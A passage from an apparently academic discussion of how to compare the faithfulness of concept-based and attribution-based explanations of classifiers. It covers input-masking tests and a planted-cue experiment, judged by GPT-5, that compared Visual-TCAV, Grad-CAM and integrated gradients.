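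A more promising approach is to fix a set of changes to the input, such as masking certain words, and ask each explanation to predict the change in output. This extends Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition to explanations of different kinds. An attribution method adds up the scores of the masked words. A concept method could measure the concept amounts again after the masking and predict

Δ̂ = Σₖ αₖ(uₖ − uₖ′),

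where uₖ′ is the new amount and αₖ is the concept's importance for the predicted class.

In the review with two copies of "superb", removing one copy has no effect, and removing both causes a drop of 0.6. No pair of fixed word scores can predict both results, but a "praise" concept with an importance of 0.6 can if its amount stays at 1 until both copies are gone. The concept method has an advantage here because it runs part of the model on the altered text, while the attribution method has to predict the result from the original text alone. Barring the concept method from measuring the altered text would remove this advantage, but the method would then need some other way to link words to concepts.

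The choice of changes can also favor some methods over others. Masking words suits methods that score words, and redrawing a zebra without its stripes suits a method with a "striped" concept. Changes to the hidden layer would exclude most attribution methods, which score only the input. A fair comparison would have to include several kinds of change to the input and report the results for each separately.

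Mapping the concepts back to the input would allow ordinary removal tests. COCKATIEL already masks words one at a time to see how much each affects a concept, and *FaCT* splits a concept's activation exactly into contributions from pixels. Multiplying these effects by the concepts' importances and adding them up gives a score for each word or pixel:

φᵢ = Σₖ αₖ × (effect of feature i on concept k).

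This favours attribution methods, because it discards the information that distinguishes a concept explanation. De Santis and colleagues give the example of a golf ball, whose dimples and round shape occupy the same pixels. An explanation that credits the dimples and one that credits the shape could produce the same heat map and the same deletion score, even if only one is right. A bad score would also be hard to interpret, because the concepts, their importances or the mapping could be at fault.

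De Santis and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison with planted cues. They trained one classifier on plain photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, and another on photographs that each had a coloured letter tag for the class. Tests with the wrong tags confirmed that the second classifier relied on the tags for cucumbers and taxis. They showed GPT-5 the explanations for 60 images from each classifier and asked whether the object or the tag mattered more.

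| Explanation | Correct | "Don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Visual-TCAV | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 65.8% | 0.0% |

This test uses the same question for every method and has a known answer, so it avoids the problem of units. But it favours Visual-TCAV, which was given the two candidate concepts in advance and produced a number for each, while GPT-5 had to judge the other methods from a single heat map. "Don't know" answers also counted as wrong, and without them Grad-CAM was correct about 84% of the time. The score also depends on how well GPT-5 reads each kind of picture, so it reflects the picture's clarity as well as the method's faithfulness.

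A fairer version would compute the answer instead of relying on a reader to interpret the heat map. The experimenters know where each tag is, so they could add up the heat map's attribution inside the tag and over the object, and compare the larger total with the larger concept attribution. They could also include cues the user had not thought to name. Grad-CAM might highlight an unexpected watermark, whereas Visual-TCAV can score only concepts that someone has supplied.
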